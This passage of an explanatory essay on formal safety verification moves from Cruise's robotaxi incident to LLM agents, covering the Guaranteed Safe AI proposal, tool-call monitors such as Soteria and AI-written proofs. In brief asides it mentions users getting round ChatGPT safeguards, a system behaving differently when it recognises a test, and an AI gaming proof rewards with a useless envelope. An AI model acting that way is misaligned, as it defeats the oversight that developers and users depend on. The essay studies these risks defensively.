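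Pulling over was a fallback intended to get a damaged car out of traffic. In a safety case, the car's ability to steer to the kerb and stop might well support the claim that it reaches a safe position after a collision. The manoeuvre worked as designed in this accident, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car. A useful defeater to that claim would have been "unless the car misjudges what it has hit". Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision.

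Cruise's first accounts to the authorities left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, and in 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The UN rules will also depend on companies' reports to show whether a safety case still holds once the vehicles are on the road.

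## What carries over to general AI agents

Each controller discussed so far does one job on one machine. A general AI agent is a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text, connected to tools such as a file system, a mailbox or a web browser. The agent chooses a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the agent chooses the next call. This is a closed loop because each call changes what the later calls act on.

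### The two loops item by item

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to put new prices into its catalogue files and email the catalogue to a list of customers. The task fits the standard formal model that Manganaris and colleagues describe, but filling in the model is difficult. The model has states, actions, possible transitions, initial states, and labels for which basic statements are true in each state. The step count below is a rough guess for a task of this size.

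| Item | Cruise control benchmark | Catalogue agent | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Six numbers | All files and messages, the text the agent has read so far, and what the customers know | For the software, but not for the people |
| Plant model | Equations of motion for two cars | The rules of the file system and mail server, and the customers' reactions | For the software, but not for the people |
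| Initial set | Ranges of positions and speeds | Every possible folder and wording of the request, including text that an attacker has hidden in a file | Yes, but no tool can bound the LLM's output over it |
| Unsafe set | Gap below 10 + 1.4 × speed | An email to an address that is not on the list; an email that misleads a customer | For the first, but not for the second |
| Controller size | 100 neurons | Billions of weights | Yes, but far too large for closed-loop tools |
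| Step count | 50 runs of the network | 40 tool calls of about 100 runs each | Yes, about 4,000 runs |
| Fallback | Braking | Stopping, asking a person, restoring files from a backup | For the files, but not for emails already sent |

The controller's output is a problem as well as its size. The cruise control network outputs one number, which a tool can bound with an interval. An LLM writes a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token call has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. An interval is no use for these, since a customer's address and a competitor's may differ by one letter.

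The firm could improve the fallback by changing the plant. If the mail server held every message for an hour, stopping the agent would remain a safe option for that hour.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI in general. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. In a closed-loop proof, the plant equations and disturbances serve as the world model, and the unsafe set as the specification.

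Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing isn't enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers look for inputs that the testers missed, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

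"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. On its verifier scale, automated search for bad inputs, which is close to falsification, is at level 4 of 10, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. Strong guarantees need at least level 8. On its world model scale, it places hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5 of 5. This seems generous, because level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and the plant models in closed-loop verification rarely have such a proof.

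Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had made a more ambitious proposal in 2023, in which chips, sensors and other machines would carry proofs that they meet their specifications, and verified code would replace neural networks where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as Python code. The team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark would make it illegal to build general AI without at least a quantitative safety bound.

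### Objections and replies

Critics object first that nobody has an adequate model of people or the open world. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

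Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can allow a whole set of human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and the verifier then checks the specification for each one. The highway proof did this by allowing the other car any acceleration within its limits. But physics limits what a car can do, and there is no similar limit on what a reader might do with an email. If the model allows every reaction, almost no email can be proved harmless, but excluding any reaction requires a justification.

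Another reply is to accept an uncertain model and weaken the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a claim proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 96% for a task of 40 tool calls and 37% for one of 1,000. Someone also has to measure ε, and an attacker can steer the agent towards situations where the model is wrong.

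They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen and use a model that people can check.

The second objection is that a property has to be specified before it can be verified, as Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has no agreed definition. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose and criticise specifications, and specifying the whole system instead of its parts. The second suggestion works for keeping a car in its lane, but a misleading email is no easier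 to define for the whole system than for the LLM.

The third objection is that a proof holds only under its assumptions. Engineers formally verified part of the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions helped in the highway study, but the racing car's explicit lidar model was still wrong about shiny surfaces.

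The most convincing reply is to start with narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that provably reject anyone without the right credentials. A synthesiser that checks orders against a fixed list needs no model of the human body, although it would miss a dangerous sequence not on the list. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI. Part of the speaker's reasoning is that developers who used only verified tools would be uncompetitive.

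### Formal rules for agents' actions

Developers already put simple guards on tool calls, such as a limit on payments. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), these guards typically check only the pending call and perhaps one fact from earlier in the session. Some harmful actions take several calls, each of which looks harmless. For example, the catalogue agent may have good reasons to read the payroll file and to email a customer, but it must not email the customer anything from that file.

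Several groups have therefore written rules about whole sequences of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about which calls must come before or after others. Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and checks whether the rules would still hold. *MENTOR* (2026) also restricts the values that the agent may pass to a tool, and advises the agent on which call would make progress. One version blocks the tokens of unsafe calls while the LLM is still writing them.

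He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, add a proof before the first call. An LLM drafts formal rules from a company's written policy, and people check and complete them. One airline rule requires every cancellation to follow a check, on the same reservation, that no flight has been flown. The agent then writes a plan with branches, and an automated verifier works out what values the plan's variables could have at each stage. It uses these to check that:

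- every call has valid inputs;
- the plan can't get stuck;
- every path through the plan obeys the rules.

In one example, the plan cancels any reservation made in the last 24 hours without checking whether the passenger has already flown, so the verifier rejects it. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four LLMs on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the four.

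| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without a violation, no guard | Completed without a violation, best rival guard | Completed without a violation, Soteria | Cost per task, no guard and Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Retail orders (114) | 54% | 47% | 39% | 90% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30% | 12% | 9% | 19% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

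Soteria had no violations with any of the LLMs, while no rival guard kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations. The perfect score mainly confirms that the monitor works, because the monitor blocks whatever the scoring counts as a violation. A harmful action that no rule covers would not be counted as a violation. He and colleagues had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

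The completion rates are more informative. On bookings and orders, the agent completed more tasks with Soteria than without any guard, so the plans helped. On the file tasks, which are closest to the catalogue example, it completed fewer with Soteria, but most of the tasks it completed without a guard involved a violation. Each benchmark had between 24 and 41 rules, which took a few hours to write.

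### Why these rules resemble a control envelope

A reachability tool has to bound the network's behavior, which is infeasible for an LLM. A control envelope restricts which actions the network is allowed to take, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Agent-C, MENTOR and Soteria all use this approach. Soteria also computes something like a reachable set, but for the plan, and the LLM can depart from the plan. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 20% of tasks still had violations when the agent had verified plans but no monitor, and none did with the monitor.

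The braking envelope came with a proof that a car obeying it never hits the obstacle. The airline agent's rules are the company's policy, and nobody has proved that following them keeps customers from harm.

The braking envelope also permits full braking at all times, but an agent's rules may leave it with no good option. It might cancel a booking and then find that it isn't allowed to make the replacement. Simplex designs avoid this by always keeping a safe fallback available. Soteria's plans can help if the agent follows them and the tools behave as described.

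Monitors for agents also have a sensing problem. MENTOR uses a second LLM to translate requests and tool outputs into the events that its rules refer to, so the rules can fail if that LLM misreads something, just as a proof about steering can fail if TaxiNet misreads its input. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that rules about past calls depend on trustworthy records of where data came from. In the payroll example, the monitor would need a record showing that a sentence in an email came from the payroll file, even if the agent had reworded it.

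### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs used to take years of expert work, but AI is changing this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company's LLM, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

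The result has most of the parts of a complete safety claim. The initial set is every input under 64 MB to any of 239 test programs. The unsafe set is crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux serves as the plant. The proofs assume a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out bugs outside the unsafe set, so a library that decoded an image wrongly without crashing could still pass.

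Nobody has to read these proofs to trust them, because a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, checks them. They are too long to read, at 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) or a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that proof writing is one of the best uses of LLMs, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the LLM has to try again.

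People still need to read the specification and the system model. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that the checker cannot verify. A person guided the agent that wrote the specification.

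AI is less reliable at this part of the work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software had almost perfect syntax but matched the code only about 46% of the time. It also describes an LLM that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The LLM made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

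AI could take over much of the expert work on differential dynamic logic proofs for control loops, and might find safety envelopes for machines that have none. But a proof that a car can always stop would still pass the checker if it assumed stronger brakes than the car has. An AI rewarded for finishing proofs might also write a useless envelope that counts as safe because it forbids every command.

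Making proofs easier to produce will probably help less with neural networks than with ordinary software. Programmers usually have reasons to expect their code to work that a proof can build on, but a network's weights come with no such reasons. The worst-case complexity results also apply no matter who writes the proof.

For agents, it may therefore be more practical to verify what they produce. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from C to Rust and has to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how the AI found the translation. The catalogue agent could write a script to update the files and prove that the script changes only the prices. Someone would still have to check that the prices were right and read the email before it went out.
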